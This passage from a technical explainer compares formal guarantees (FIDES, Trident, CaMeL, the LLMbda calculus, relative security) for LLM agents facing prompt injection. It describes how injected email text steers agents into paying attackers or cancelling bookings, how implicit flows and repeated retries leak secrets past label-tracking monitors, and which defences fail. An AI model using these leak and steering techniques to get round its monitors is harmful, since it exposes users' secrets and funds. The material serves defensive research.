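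The definition of explicit secrecy compares the effects of the same sequence of calls, so it does not cover what an observer learns from which calls the agent made. Suppose the agent reads the confidential attendee list and opens the caterer's allergy form only if a guest has an allergy. Opening the form sends no data from the list, so explicit secrecy holds. But the caterer's website records the visit, which reveals that at least one guest has an allergy. The definition also leaves out timing and the size of network messages.

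A stronger property, noninterference, requires that nothing an observer sees depends on the secrets. Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive because, once the agent had read anything secret, FIDES would have to refuse every call that might have a public effect.

### The five conditions behind Trident's theorems

Trident's theorems limit which calls can run and how many different traces an attacker can cause. They hold however badly the models behave, but only under five conditions:

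1. **Isolation.** Every tool call goes through the monitor, and each model receives only the text meant for it. The planner cannot see private logs or how long hidden steps take.
2. **Accurate declarations.** Each tool correctly declares everything it may read, select or change.
3. **Correct storage.** The monitor carries these dependencies into every result and treats unknown ones as untrusted. The number and order of items in a list reveal nothing that the monitor has not charged for.
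4. **Sound policies and approvals.** The root policy stays fixed during a task, the solver never wrongly confirms that one policy fits inside another, and each approval covers exactly the call that the user saw.
5. **Orderly execution.** Steps run one at a time, and every tool call that the monitor permits finishes successfully.

The last condition is hard to meet because networks fail. If the connection drops just after the bank receives the payment to the caterer, the monitor may get no confirmation that it succeeded. Trident's payment rule permits one successful payment, but a second attempt could then pay the caterer twice. ScopeGate reduces this risk by requiring some calls to have an idempotency key, a unique reference that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request.

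The limit on traces holds the user's decisions fixed, so it does not count what an attacker achieves by persuading the user to approve a call.

### A programming language that tracks labels

FIDES's theorem covers a particular kind of agent loop. CaMeL lets the planner write any program in its restricted Python, but it has no comparable theorem. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every operation passes the labels on. The paper's main theorem covers all programs in the language, including those that a model writes while the agent is running.

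The theorem proves a form of noninterference that allows for random model outputs and for programs that never finish. Take two starting points that differ only in data the observer may not see. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of each visible result from the two starting points. There must be a third set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, such that for every result

μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω

If both programs always finish, μ and ν must be equal. If they sometimes fail to finish, or a policy stops them, μ and ν can differ, so an observer can learn something about the secret from whether the program finishes. The statistical distance between μ and ν (half the sum of |μ − ν| over all visible results) is at most the average of the two failure rates. For example, if a program fails 10% of the time with one secret and 30% with another, the distance is at most 0.2.

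This channel is more serious if an attacker can use it repeatedly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL allows this. Its interpreter tracks labels but runs inside an ordinary loop that gets a new program from the planner after a failure. Whether a policy blocks a program can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Because 10⁸ < 2²⁷, 27 attempts can reveal an eight-digit account number. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's designers acknowledge the problem and censor the information that passes between attempts, but this gives no formal guarantee.

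They also found a leak inside the interpreter itself. It correctly blocks a program that sends an email directly under a secret condition. It misses a program like this one, which does the same thing in two steps:

```
quiet = True
alert = True
if guest_has_allergy: quiet = False
if quiet: alert = False
if alert: send_email("caterer", "Hello")
```

If a guest has an allergy, the third line sets `quiet` to false and labels it secret. The interpreter then skips the assignment in the fourth line, so `alert` stays true and keeps its public label, and the last line sends the email. If no guest has an allergy, `alert` becomes false and no email goes out. The message contains nothing secret, but its arrival reveals that a guest has an allergy. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak for decades.

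The LLMbda calculus stops a run when a secret condition would change the public conversation. Its test agent also debugs each program in a simulated world first, which avoids retries on real data. With no attacks present, this agent completed 75% of AgentDojo's banking tasks using GPT-5.2, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attempts.

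The language also lets a program endorse untrusted data, and the agent may write endorsements into its own plan. A second theorem shows that endorsement cannot be used to leak secrets. Endorsing data does not make it true, so an agent that endorses the account number in the caterer's email can still pay the attacker.

### Comparison with an agent that never obeys

Noninterference would rule out even a calendar assistant that shares the user's free times as intended. Dongol's precisely defined comparison with a reference agent that never follows instructions in untrusted text avoids this problem.

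A pair of possible secrets σ₁ and σ₂ leaks if some input lets the attacker tell them apart. The agent is relatively secure if, for every pair,

(σ₁, σ₂) leaks from the agent ⟹ (σ₁, σ₂) leaks from the reference agent

The attacker may use a different input on the reference agent. An injection that makes the assistant send the calendar therefore doesn't count against the assistant, because the attacker could have got the calendar from the reference agent by asking for a meeting.

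Dongol analysed 25 small example agents with proofs in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. These are some of the verdicts:

| Defence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text | Leaks | The model may obey marked text. |
| A limit of one message per run | Leaks if the agent reads the attacker's email before sending its own message | The planted instruction can use up the limit first. |
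| Approval of a tool | Leaks | The attacker's call can use the approval. |
| Approval of an exact call | Secure if the attacker sees only the messages, but leaks through their timing | A planted call that matches the approved one sends it early. |
| A list of permitted web addresses | Secure against the two attacks modelled, but another one leaks | A secret can decide whether the agent opens a permitted page. |
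| Two models without labels | Leaks | The quarantined model can copy private notes into its answer. |
| Two models with labels like CaMeL's | Secure if refused calls stay hidden | The monitor blocks every reply based on the notes, including honest ones. |
| The same labels, with a plan that branches on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks | The agent's choice between two public messages reveals one bit. |

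The definitions can disagree. Explicit secrecy accepts the agent in the last row, because neither message contains private data, but rejects the calendar assistant. Relative security does the opposite. Dongol did not model CaMeL's stricter mode, which is meant to stop the leak in the last row.

A relatively secure agent may still leak much more than its user intended. Suppose the task lets a stranger guess a secret code once and tells them only whether the guess was right, but an injection makes the agent send the whole code. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two codes, some guess would be right for one and wrong for the other. Dongol also gives a stricter definition, which rejects this agent by requiring that the attacker's input to the reference agent not depend on the secret.

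The analysis covers leaks but no other harms. It also leaves out tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

### One harmful bit and a false summary

Suppose the worker asks the agent to cancel next month's booking if the caterer's email says the company is closing. A sentence planted in the email can change the quarantined model's answer from no to yes. If that answer is all the planner learns from the email, Trident's theorem allows two traces. The bound holds, but one of them cancels a booking the worker wanted to keep.

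This is branch steering, and *Trident* acknowledges that a single bit can cause it if the policy permits the harmful action. Here the policy could require approval for every cancellation.

A false summary can do harm without any tool call, for example if the user pays an account whose number appears in it. Trident's monitor fills in hidden text when it shows the user the final answer, but the trace in the theorem records only its handle. Two runs can therefore have the same trace even if they give the user opposite summaries.

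FIDES checks its policies only before tool calls, because its designers treat answers to the user as harmless. But the final answer also has a label, and Costa and colleagues note that a developer could check policies there too. An application could use the label to warn the worker that the summary draws on an outside email.

### Does a proof about a model cover the running code?

Lean has checked the proofs of both Trident theorems, but they concern a mathematical model of the monitor. The monitor that runs is a Python program. *Trident* verifies selected parts of it with Nagini, a tool that proves properties of Python code. These parts enforce policies, count budgets, carry and check labels, check that answers are in the permitted range, and update the policies' state.

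The researchers leave verification of the full program to future work, so a mistake elsewhere in the code could break the guarantee even though the proof is correct. ScopeGate's bug shows how a model and its code can differ. A proof that treated amounts as ordinary numbers would not have caught the bug, because NaN exists only in the program.

The LLMbda calculus comes closer to covering the running code, because Garby and colleagues proved that the agent's interpreter matches the language's formal definition. The proof doesn't cover the code that contacts the model over the network, and it assumes that the model's answers follow a fixed probability distribution for each conversation. In the banking tests, the tools were simulations written in the language itself. A real payment service would be outside the language, so somebody would have to label its results correctly.

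Dongol's proofs, about 31,600 lines in Isabelle, apply to a real agent only if its developer can establish seven assumptions. One is that starting a new session removes everything the model retained from untrusted text. ChatGPT's memory violated this assumption in the SpAIware attack. Claude Code helped write the proofs and Isabelle checked them, but people had to check that the formal definitions matched the ones in the paper.
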